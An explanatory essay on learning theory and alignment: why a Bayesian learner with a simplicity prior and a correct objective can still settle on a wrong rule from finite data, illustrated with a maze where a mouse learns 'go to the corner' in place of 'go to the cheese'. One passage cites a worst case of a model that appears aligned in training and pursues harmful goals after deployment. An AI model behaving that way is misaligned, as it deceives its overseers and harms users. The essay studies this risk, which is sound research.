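# Can a Bayesian learner with a correct objective still learn the wrong thing from finite data?

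## The question and the ideas it rests on

A Bayesian learner is a procedure that starts with a degree of belief in each of many hypotheses and revises those beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. Statisticians use it as an idealised model of learning from examples. Some machine-learning researchers also use it to model the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

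Suppose the designers have set the right objective, so that the behaviour they want scores better than any other over the whole range of cases that training draws on. The learner sees only a finite number of those cases, and it starts with a preference for simple hypotheses. In theory, it can still settle on a different behaviour, according to *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want). The paper concludes that specifying the objective perfectly is therefore not enough.

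In a small computer game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese and receives a reward when it gets there. In most of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the rule the designers want, "go to the cheese", earns nearly the same reward as "go to the corner". This version of the game comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). It builds on an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), where agents ran to the usual corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Real agents may not follow either rule consistently. The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

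### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The vocabulary is easiest to state for a learner that makes predictions, so let the task be to guess, for each maze, which square holds the reward. The corner rule and the cheese rule are now two hypotheses. Before any data arrive the learner gives each of them a weight, its prior probability. A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and "the top-left corner" is shorter than any rule that has to include what cheese looks like. Say the corner rule starts with 20 times the weight of the cheese rule. (This number and the others in the maze example are invented for illustration.)

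Each training example is a maze with a mark on the reward's square, and whoever makes the marks gets one in ten wrong. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the data that actually came in. Where the cheese lies in the corner, both rules name the same square, both gave a correct mark a probability of 0.9, and the balance between them stays where it was. Where the cheese lies elsewhere, the rules disagree. If a slip in such a maze always puts the mark in the corner, then the cheese rule gave a mark on the cheese a probability of 0.9 and the corner rule gave it 0.1. A maze of this sort is a distinguishing example. The posterior, meaning the weights after the data, comes from multiplying and then rescaling so that everything adds up to one:

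posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

One distinguishing maze, correctly marked, changes the odds for the corner rule from 20:1 to 20:9. A second changes them to 20:81, which makes the cheese rule more probable. If one maze in a hundred is distinguishing, a sample of a hundred contains one on average, and one correctly marked maze leaves about 69% of the posterior on the wrong rule. The noise matters because, with perfect marks, a mark on the cheese would have had probability zero under the corner rule, and a single distinguishing maze would have ruled it out.

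The prior is one form of inductive bias, which is anything besides fit to the data that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, count every assumption built into a model as inductive bias, including its architecture. Some biases rule hypotheses out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for one that ranks hypotheses without excluding any. A simplicity prior that gives the cheese rule a small but non-zero weight is soft in this sense.

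The last term to define is population loss. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the true risk of a rule as the probability that it gets a randomly picked case wrong, and its empirical error as the share of cases it gets wrong in the sample. True risk is the population loss when each mistake counts as one point. A learner can calculate the empirical error but not the true risk. In the maze example, the cheese rule has a population loss of 10%, all of it due to bad marks, and the corner rule has 10.8%, a difference that is hard to detect in a hundred mazes.

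An objective is correct when the population loss is lowest at the intended behaviour. The maze objective is still correct despite the bad marks, because the cheese rule has the lower loss on average. But in a finite sample, the other rule may have the lower loss.

### Wrong objective, tied solutions, too few examples

A mouse that ignores the cheese may be doing what its objective rewards. If the designers had rewarded it for reaching the corner, more data would only have made it better at reaching the corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such failures, in which the designers' specification is flawed, from failures in which the specification is right but the system still pursues another goal.

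An objective can also be wrong even if nobody wrote a bad reward. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the picture of the skin lacked, in which case the most accurate predictor on the training data had to use it. In deployment there would be no ink, because the network would be helping to make the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues class this as a structural failure. By the definition above, the objective was incorrect, since its best solution was not the one anybody wanted.

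Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of every training maze. The rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then have exactly the same population loss, and a million more mazes would not distinguish them. This is an example of underspecification, a term D'Amour and colleagues apply to any training pipeline that could return many predictors with similar risk on the training distribution. Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast, using a model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with an infectious period of ten days fits as well as 0.7 a day with two days, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. In their simulation, two parameter pairs that fitted the same early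 data identically gave predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The wider spread, rather than the lower average, is the evidence of underspecification, because a structural fault would be expected to hurt all the copies in the same way.

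If the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a hundred, the rules no longer tie. The cheese rule has the lower population loss, and a large enough sample would reveal this. But a sample of 50 mazes has about a 60% chance of containing no such maze (0.99 to the power 50), and even when it contains one, the prior may still outweigh the evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use α for the share of these distinguishing mazes in training. More data of the same kind can help whenever α is above zero, although it may take a very large amount. It cannot help when α is zero, because the rules then tie.

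The looser definition in D'Amour and colleagues, which requires only "similar" risk, covers both true ties and small differences in risk. Risks of 10% and 10.8% are similar, so some of what they label underspecification may be a shortage of distinguishing examples. The two are hard to tell apart from inside a project. Someone who has checked 50 mazes and found the cheese in the corner every time can't say whether α is zero or one in a hundred. The remedies differ, since a true tie calls for different data or a different inductive bias.

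Besides sample size, the point at which training stops can let a small α go unnoticed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that stops within some margin ε of the best attainable average reward, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that heads for the corner in every maze already counts as good enough. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias, which they leave out of the model.

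A wrong objective falls outside the question. Ties and shortages of examples are what it is about.

### Oversimplifying and overfitting

The familiar mistake with a small sample is the opposite one, overfitting, in which the learner chooses a hypothesis complicated enough to match the accidents of the sample. Such a hypothesis has a low empirical error but a high true risk. For example, a mouse that memorised the routes through its 50 training mazes, including the slips of the marker, would score perfectly on those mazes and get lost in the next one. A preference for simplicity is the standard protection against overfitting.

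Wilson's running example shows the protection at work, and with a small change it shows the price as well. Fit a curve to some points using a polynomial with many powers of x, and add a penalty that grows with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

Here wⱼ is the coefficient on the j-th power. If the points lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the line has the smallest penalty, so the learner chooses it. Suppose instead that the true curve has a slight bend. With few points, including the bend improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, so the learner still returns a straight line. Each further point adds to the line's misfit while the penalty on a given bend stays the same, so with enough points the learner includes the bend. In Wilson's tests, a penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order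 and an unpenalised 15th-order one, at every sample size and on all three problems he tried. So the preference that causes oversimplification is usually useful. It does harm when the detail it leaves out is rare in the data and important to the designers.

Oversimplifying also differs from underfitting in classical learning theory, where a learner underfits because its hypothesis class contains no good hypothesis. The Bayesian mouse has the cheese rule in its class, but gives it a low weight and lacks the evidence to raise that weight.

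The usual check for overfitting barely detects this problem. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitted rules, which fail on fresh cases from the training distribution, from shortcuts, which fail only when the distribution changes. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions varied. When α is one in a hundred, the corner rule is nearly a shortcut of this kind. Its shortfall on fresh mazes from the training distribution would be 0.8 points, which could easily go undetected with a test set of ordinary size.

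Theorems about generalisation don't close the gap. Wilson gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a hypothesis h with prior P(h) after n independent examples, when losses lie between 0 and 1:

population loss ≤ sample loss + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

If the corner rule has 20/21 of the prior, the sample is a thousand mazes and the confidence level is 95%, the square root comes to about 0.04. So, at that confidence level, the corner rule's true error rate is at most four percentage points above its error rate in the sample. This bound is correct but doesn't help, because the corner rule does predict well on average. It fails only in the one maze in a hundred where it matters which rule the mouse has learned.

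Researchers disagree about how much a preference for simple hypotheses helps prediction. Wilson holds that combining a flexible set of hypotheses with such a preference is provably useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to accounts of this type that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction. The bound above is compatible with their objection. It holds for any prior fixed in advance, so a hypothesis benefits from a high prior whether or not that prior tracked simplicity.

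### Averaging, drawing, and keeping the most probable

A posterior assigns a weight to each hypothesis, but the learner must still choose how to use those weights. It can average the predictions of all the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. It can draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and act on that one alone. Or it can keep only the most probable hypothesis, which is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. These three methods give different results in the maze example.

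| Distinguishing mazes seen, all correctly marked | Chance that a draw is the corner rule | Averaged prediction that the reward is in the corner, in a new distinguishing maze | Rule kept under MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 86% | corner |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | corner |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | cheese |
| 3 | 3% | 12% | cheese |

After one distinguishing maze, the averaging learner still favours the corner but gives the cheese a 35% probability. A designer could use that doubt, for instance by having the mouse stop and ask. The MAP learner has the same posterior, but its behaviour shows no doubt. After two such mazes, MAP switches entirely to the cheese, while one draw in five from the posterior still produces a corner-seeker.

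Engineers usually deploy a trained network with a single setting of the weights and rarely average predictions over many settings. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes classical training as a search for the weights that best fit the data after a penalty is applied. The penalty acts as a prior, so the result is a MAP solution. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) argues that this is not Bayesian inference, because only one setting of the weights contributes to the prediction. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that averaging is most valuable when the data do not strongly favour any one setting, which is normally the case for modern networks.

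There is also evidence that training a network resembles drawing a function at random from the Bayesian posterior. Engineers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, using a random batch of examples each time. Two runs can therefore produce different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits a training set, and compared this with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated closely across a range of architectures and datasets, and the posterior strongly favoured functions of low complexity. Smaller differences remained, which depended on the training settings, and the posterior was itself an estimate.

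Drawing from the posterior and MAP can give different results when the hypotheses are points in a space of weights. The most probable point may lie on a narrow peak. The chance that a draw lands in a region is that region's total posterior probability, so a draw may be more likely to land in a broad region of slightly less probable points. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives this as the reason one random draw often does better on test data than the point of lowest loss. The effect could be unwelcome for the mouse if the corner rule occupies the broad region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their argument about alignment on this possibility, but they grant that SGD may not find the weights the posterior favours. Results about Bayesian learners are therefore predictions about trained networks, and experiments have to check them.

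### Why alignment researchers ask

Most current methods for aligning AI systems work through the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour or on people's judgements of its answers, and rely on it to learn the intended rule. The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a weakness of this approach, which is that infinitely many functions agree on a training set and disagree elsewhere. AISI's *Learning Theory* argues that inductive biases, "rather than the empirical loss, govern how the model will act in the wild". In the worst case it describes, a model looks just like an aligned one during training and pursues harmful goals after deployment.

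The agenda offers this as the premise of a research programme, without measurements, and mainly concerns new kinds of input. But a shortage of distinguishing examples can also cause failures in rare cases that the training distribution already contains. How worrying this is depends partly on which solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that behaviour faithful to human values, with all their exceptions and edge cases, is more complicated, and in that case a preference for simplicity would lead the learner away from it.

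## How much data a Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior needs

A simplicity prior usually weights each rule by the length of its code, a string of bits that describes the rule in some fixed language. A rule whose code is L bits long gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most one if no rule's code is the beginning of another's. If the corner rule takes 10 bits and the cheese rule takes 30, the corner rule starts with 2²⁰ times as much weight, or about a million to one. As before, the two rules disagree in 1% of mazes.

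If every mark is correct, this head start makes no difference, because a single distinguishing maze rules out the corner rule. The chance that n random mazes contain no such maze is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 mazes and 0.05 for 300.

Now let one mark in ten be wrong, and let the learner know this rate. (A learner that assumed perfect marks would throw out both rules at the first slip in an ordinary maze.) In a distinguishing maze, a correct mark is nine times as probable under the cheese rule as under the corner rule, which is worth log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. A wrong mark counts 3.17 bits the other way. The average per distinguishing maze is therefore

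0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits

Closing a gap of 20 bits takes about eight such mazes. They make up 1% of the sample, so the learner needs about 790 mazes in all. After 790 mazes, the corner rule still has about a 55% chance of being ahead, and it takes about 1,600 mazes to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Share of wrong marks | Average evidence per distinguishing maze | Mazes until the average evidence reaches 20 bits |
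|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.54 bits | 790 |
| 20% | 1.20 bits | 1,670 |
| 30% | 0.49 bits | 4,090 |
| 40% | 0.12 bits | 17,100 |

The number of mazes needed depends less on the prior odds than on how rarely the rules disagree. Squaring the odds, from a million to one to a trillion to one, only doubles the number. If the rules disagreed in one maze in 10,000, the learner would need 79,000 mazes instead of 790.

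### A ceiling on total error

A realistic learner has far more than two rules to choose from, and the intended one may have rivals of every length. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a bound that holds whatever the rivals are. It concerns a learner that averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and let pₜ be the probability the learner gave to the t-th mark just before seeing it. If the marks contain no noise, then over an unlimited run

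Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ ln(1/w)

The learner's probability for the whole run of data is a weighted sum over hypotheses. The true hypothesis gives the actual data probability one, so it contributes its full weight w, and the learner's probability for the run is at least w. That probability is also the product of all the pₜ, so the sum of −ln pₜ is at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − pₜ is never larger than −ln pₜ, the sum of (1 − pₜ) is also at most ln(1/w).

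For a 30-bit rule, a learner that makes each guess at random in proportion to its beliefs can expect at most 30 × ln 2, or about 20.8, mistakes, however many mazes it sees. The expected number may be much lower. If the corner rule and the cheese rule are the only candidates, the learner can expect about one mistake, in the first maze where the two rules disagree.

With noisy marks no predictor can be right every time, so the bound instead limits the distance between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter uses the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total again has the ceiling ln(1/w). A second inequality turns this into losses:

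√(learner's loss) − √(loss of a predictor that knows the truth) ≤ √(2 ln(1/w))

If 10% of the marks are wrong, a predictor that knows the cheese rule loses an average of 1,000 points over 10,000 mazes. A learner that gave the rule a prior probability of 2^-30 (30 bits) loses an average of at most about 1,450. Over a million mazes, the figures are 100,000 and about 104,100, so the limit on the learner's extra loss falls from about 45% of the predictor's loss to about 4%.

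Ray Solomonoff's version of this learner, from the 1960s, includes every computable probability distribution among its hypotheses. Each gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it on some chosen universal computer, so the ceiling becomes K ln 2. Hutter argues by counting that any learner must make on the order of K errors in most environments of complexity K, so another prior could not do much better overall.

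A ceiling on total error does not limit when the errors occur. As Hutter notes, after a fixed number of observations it gives no guarantee about the next one. He shows that after an unbroken run of n ones, a Solomonoff learner assigns probability roughly 2 to the power −K(n) to the next symbol being a zero, which is unusually high when n has a short description. If the ones represent sunrises, the learner doubts the sunrise on day 2²⁰ more than on a typical day near it, because "ones until step 2²⁰, then a zero" is a short program consistent with the data so far. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, Hutter gives a better guarantee, which is that the expected squared distance at the n-th example is at most ln(1/w)/n, up to a constant factor.

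### How many examples are enough

For a learner that keeps a single rule, the useful bound is one on how often that rule is wrong. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) derives one for noise-free labels. Take a rule that disagrees with the intended one in more than a share ε of cases. The probability that it nevertheless fits m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There may be many such rules, and the probability that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. For a set of N rules that sum is at most N e^(−εm). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

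m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

Description length comes in through the size of the set, since there are at most 2ᴷ rules of K bits or fewer. A learner that keeps the most probable rule keeps the shortest one that fits the data. The intended rule fits, so if it has K bits, the rule the learner keeps has at most K bits too, even if it is the wrong one. This gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

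error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

(A learner that draws a rule from its posterior may land on a longer one, for which the bound is weaker.)

Short rules are safer, even without the assumption that the world is simple, because there are few of them and so few chances for a bad one to fit the data by accident. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that a set of rules is small exactly when a short string of bits can pick out any one of them.

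For the 30-bit cheese rule, an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 mazes, compared with 300 when the corner rule was the only rival. For an intended rule of a million bits the bound gives

(1,000,000 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 0.01 ≈ 69 million examples

A million bits describes only a modest hypothesis. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the bound to decision trees, where the largest term in the description length of a tree of depth d is 2ᵈ bits, so a tree that puts each input through 20 yes-or-no questions takes about a million. For a trained network, Wilson uses the model's storage size as an upper limit on its description length, and a million bits is a file of 125 kilobytes. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a version of the bound that covers programs of every length at once, so nobody has to know the length beforehand.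 At a million bits, this version adds only about 28 to the 693,150 in the numerator.

The 69 million examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be needed. The derivation treats each of the 2ᴷ rules as a separate alternative that the data must rule out. If the intended rule had a million bits but only one serious alternative, which differed from it in 1% of cases, 300 noise-free examples would separate them with 95% probability. Hutter gives an example in which a long description is easy to learn. The data are one picture, of complexity about a million bits, repeated forever. The bound on total error allows around a million errors, but once the learner has seen the picture, a sharper bound limits its future error to a small constant. The number of examples needed depends on how much each one reveals about the intended rule. Nobody has measured that for human values, so the 69 million can't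 serve as an estimate of what alignment needs.

Noise greatly increases the number of examples needed for a guarantee. If labels can be wrong in unknown ways, Wilson's square-root bound applies instead, and guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point for a million-bit rule takes about 3.5 billion examples. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) gives a finer bound, whose penalty shrinks as the error rate falls. With 10% of labels wrong, this bound reduces the figure to about 1.5 billion.

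These are again upper bounds, and a Bayesian learner with the right noise model can need much less data. In the noisy maze example, the square-root bound requires about 186,000 mazes to estimate the error of a 30-bit rule to within 0.8 points, the difference between the two rules. But 1,600 mazes are usually enough to give the cheese rule the higher posterior probability, because the Bayesian learner compares the rules on the same mazes, so the slips in mazes where they agree cancel out.

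### Whether unlimited data is always enough

Statisticians call a Bayesian learner consistent if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, approaches one as the sample grows. Kleijn (2016) states the two classical consistency theorems and their assumptions in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild technical conditions, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth outside an exceptional set with prior probability zero. His theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a distribution in the learner's set of hypotheses. It does not identify the exceptional set, so in general it can't establish whether a particular truth is outside it. However, *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* points out that a truth with positive prior probability cannot belong to a set of probability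 zero. Under a simplicity prior on a countable list of rules, every rule has positive probability, so the learner will eventually find the cheese rule, provided no other rule ties with it.

For hypotheses with infinitely many adjustable parameters, Doob's theorem gives much less comfort. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) warns that the exceptional set can then be very large, even for a prior that seems well chosen. Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 deals with individual truths instead, as *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains in comparing the two. It has two main conditions:

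- Some statistical test can tell the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that go to zero as examples accumulate.
- The prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence per example in favour of the truth over a rival. For the corner rule in the noisy mazes, it is 1% of 2.54 bits, or about 0.025 bits per maze. The second condition means that the prior must put some weight on hypotheses that take arbitrarily many examples to distinguish from the truth. Kleijn shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the data fall in an interval of known width and unknown position. Even the smallest shift of the interval makes the divergence infinite, so no prior meets the condition, but the posterior is still consistent.

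Without such conditions, a Bayesian learner can stay wrong however much data it gets. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known counterexamples in 1986. In one, the learner estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is also unknown, and for some shapes the posterior keeps gathering around wrong centres as data accumulates. According to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015), statisticians had believed before these counterexamples that all but a few abnormal priors worked well. Yet Freedman had already proved in the 1960s that inconsistency is typical in a topological sense. Kleijn interprets this as showing that priors need a further condition, of the kind Schwartz supplied, rather than that Bayesian methods are unfit.

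*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a simpler failure. The learner estimates an unknown continuous distribution, starting from a guess, H. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, in which the guess counts as much as α observations. After N observations, the estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the observed frequencies, with weights α and N. If α is fixed, the data eventually outweigh the guess.

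The problem arises when the learner also infers α. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process produce repeated values, and fewer of them when α is large. Real continuous data contain no repeats, so the learner infers that α is large and trusts its guess more. This evidence grows with the sample. If the prior on α is exponential with rate one, α settles at about 0.47 times N, and the learner keeps about 32% of its weight on the wrong guess however much data it sees. With a heavier-tailed Cauchy prior, it ends up putting all its weight on the guess. With a lighter-tailed half-normal prior, it converges to the true distribution. If the guess covers the whole range of possible values, all three priors can put some weight arbitrarily close to any distribution. Schwartz's theorem still doesn't apply, because the hypotheses are discrete and the truth is continuous, so the divergence it requires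 does not exist. Linero reports seeing this mistake in practice as a reviewer.

These failures do not affect a learner whose list of rules includes the true one with positive weight. They matter if the learner can only approximate the intended behaviour, as may well be true of a neural network. The learner also needs the correct noise model. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* shows that when the true distribution lies outside the set of hypotheses, Bayesian learning can do worse than the best available rule, even though a method that directly minimises sample error plus the Occam penalty is consistent.

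A consistent learner could still need a trillion examples. In 2000 Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart proved a theorem about how fast the posterior concentrates around the truth. For n independent examples, it gives two conditions under which nearly all the posterior lies within a radius εₙ of the truth, up to constants. First, the prior must give hypotheses within that radius a weight of at least e^(−nεₙ²). Second, the hypothesis set, apart from a part with negligible prior weight, must be small enough to cover with about e^(nεₙ²) balls of that radius. If a simplicity prior gives the truth the weight 2⁻ᴷ, the first condition holds once nεₙ² is of order K. In the maze example, the squared distance between two rules is proportional to the share of mazes in which they disagree. So if the second condition also holds, disagreement with the intended rule falls roughly as K/n,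 the same rate as in the Occam bound.

When hypotheses have continuous parameters, no single parameter setting has positive prior weight, so the bound ln(1/w) no longer applies. Hutter gives a bound that grows slowly with the sample size n, roughly as (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of parameters. This bound relies on regularity conditions that neural networks generally violate, so for them the free energy of a region of network weights replaces it.

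### The choice of description language

A rule's description length depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a built-in word for cheese, the cheese rule might take 8 bits and have a higher prior probability than the corner rule. In another language, defining cheese might lengthen the rule from the original 30 bits to 1,030. The gap between the two rules would then be 1,020 bits, and with 10% of the marks wrong, the learner would need about 40,000 mazes instead of 790.

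The usual defence of Solomonoff's prior is that the choice of universal computer matters less as data accumulates. A program for one universal computer will run on another if a translator comes first, so changing computers changes every complexity K by at most a constant. That constant makes no difference with unlimited data, but Hutter concedes that predictions from sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. He proposes measuring complexity relative to everything already known, by giving the programs that knowledge as an extra input. For example, a mouse that has encountered cheese before needs few bits to refer to it. This shortens the description of the intended rule only if the background knowledge is relevant to that rule.

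Solomonoff's prior is not computable, so anyone using it has to approximate it, and computable approximations don't always share the convergence that makes the choice of description language harmless in the ideal case. In a neural network, the architecture and training procedure determine which functions are easy to learn, without an engineer writing down a description language. We therefore can't use the claim that a behaviour is "complex" to estimate how many examples are needed until we know what is complex for that learner.

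### Limits of the training distribution

The Occam bound applies to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases. Suppose a learner's rule is wrong in 1% of such cases. If no kind of case is more than 50 times as common in use as in training, the rule is wrong in at most 50% of cases in use. The error reaches 50% if the rule fails whenever the cheese is outside the corner, and such mazes go from 1% of cases in training to 50% in use. For cases that never occur in training, the ratio of frequency in use to frequency in training is infinite, so there is no bound on the error. Hutter's bound doesn't require independent examples, but it still assumes that one fixed process generates both past and future data.

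Even on the training distribution, a model with low average loss can be dangerous, because a few errors can do great harm. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) compares two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts slightly better than model B on wide roads, where small differences in steering are harmless, but responds worse to rare hazards. It can therefore have a lower average loss and still be far more dangerous. The paper notes that ordinary learning theory relates performance on a sample to performance under the same loss and distribution, so it can't detect this failure even when estimation and optimisation are perfect.

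### Sampling requirements as well as examples

Their proposal, Aligned-PAC learning, replaces the single training objective with a population of requirements. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the branch of learning theory that includes the Occam bound.) Each requirement, which they call a "proxy", consists of a loss function, a distribution of cases and a threshold for the acceptable average loss. The learner receives a random sample of requirements, with examples for each. It aims to minimise the probability of failing a requirement drawn at random from the whole population. Improving on a requirement it already meets does not lower that probability, so excellent driving on wide roads cannot make up for a failure to avoid hazards.

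In the maze example, this could expose a simplified solution such as the corner rule. One requirement might cover only mazes with the cheese outside the corner and allow an error of 5%. The corner rule is wrong in 1% of ordinary mazes but in all of these, so every example would distinguish it from the correct rule.

Their first theorem is about checking a finished model. It scores each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model's true average loss exceeds the threshold, with a score of zero for any requirement the model meets. The quantity to estimate is the gap between the average score over the whole population and the average over the requirements used in training. For an estimate accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

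N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples for each,

both rounded up. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The evaluator also makes 3,506 draws from the training requirements, again with 10 new examples each time, which brings the total to 70,120 examples. The large N averages out the differences between requirements. The k examples keep down a bias that averaging can't remove, because chance makes a model that exactly meets a threshold appear to exceed it about half the time, and the score counts only the excesses.

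These formulas don't include description length, so the model can be arbitrarily complicated. The evaluator fixes it before drawing the test and only has to measure one quantity. The Occam bound needs K because the learner chooses its rule after seeing the data. Complexity doesn't matter when testing a fixed rule in ordinary settings either. If the rule makes no mistakes on 300 fresh noise-free cases, that shows with 95% confidence that it errs in less than 1% of cases.

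An accuracy of 0.1 is weaker than it sounds because the scores are squares. A model that meets every training requirement and misses every other requirement by 0.3, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, has a gap of only 0.09, so an estimate of zero would be within the promised accuracy. Reducing ε to 0.01 would rule out that estimate, but the simple method would then need about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that tests most requirements with very few examples and a small number of requirements with many, so the total grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

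Their other certificate looks more useful for safety. It bounds the share of requirements that a model misses by more than a margin γ, and the evaluator accepts the model only if it passes every test. Showing with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 takes 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples. If one requirement in 20 consists of mazes with the cheese outside the corner, the chance that 60 draws include none of them is about 5%. The certificate limits the risk of accepting a bad model but not the risk of rejecting a good one, so a model that just meets a threshold may fail by bad luck.

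Both results assume that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, that the evaluator draws the fresh requirements and examples independently, and that nobody has used them to choose or adjust the model. If developers change the model after a failed test, they need new requirements for the next test. The most demanding assumption is that the population of requirements represents what people want. If no requirement in it involves cheese outside the corner, the corner rule passes every test.

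The framework offers less for training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a procedure that trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that previous models failed. The procedure provably meets all the training requirements if some model can satisfy almost every requirement in the population by a margin, and if every round of training finds a nearly optimal model for its weighting. With 100 training requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 24,000 rounds are enough. The system then picks one of the trained models at random for each episode. The guarantee covers the average over that choice, so some individual models may still follow a simplified rule.

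It remains an open question how many training requirements a learner must see before it also satisfies unseen ones. They call this number the proxy complexity of learning. The question is the same as the one about finite data, with requirements in place of examples. They suggest that an AI system could write many requirements, but warn that it might share the learner's blind spots. If both favour simple rules, both may overlook the same rare cases.

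## Why a network's posterior can prefer a simpler and worse solution

A neural network's prior is a distribution over weights, often an independent bell curve for each one. This prior doesn't explicitly rank functions by simplicity, but it can still favor simple functions when many more settings of the weights produce them than produce complex ones.

### Why the posterior is not a bell curve

A straight line fitted to noisy points has one best slope and one best intercept, and changing either gives a different line. For models like this, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best parameters as data accumulate. The proof of this classical statistical result assumes that different parameters give different predictions, and that even the smallest change in the parameters affects the predictions.

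Neural networks break both assumptions. A network with a single hidden unit, for example, multiplies the input by a weight b, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by a second weight a. Doubling b and halving a leaves the function unchanged, so the best settings form a curve instead of a point. If the best function is zero everywhere, a can be zero with any b, or b can be zero with any a. The best settings then form two crossing lines, and no bell curve has that shape.

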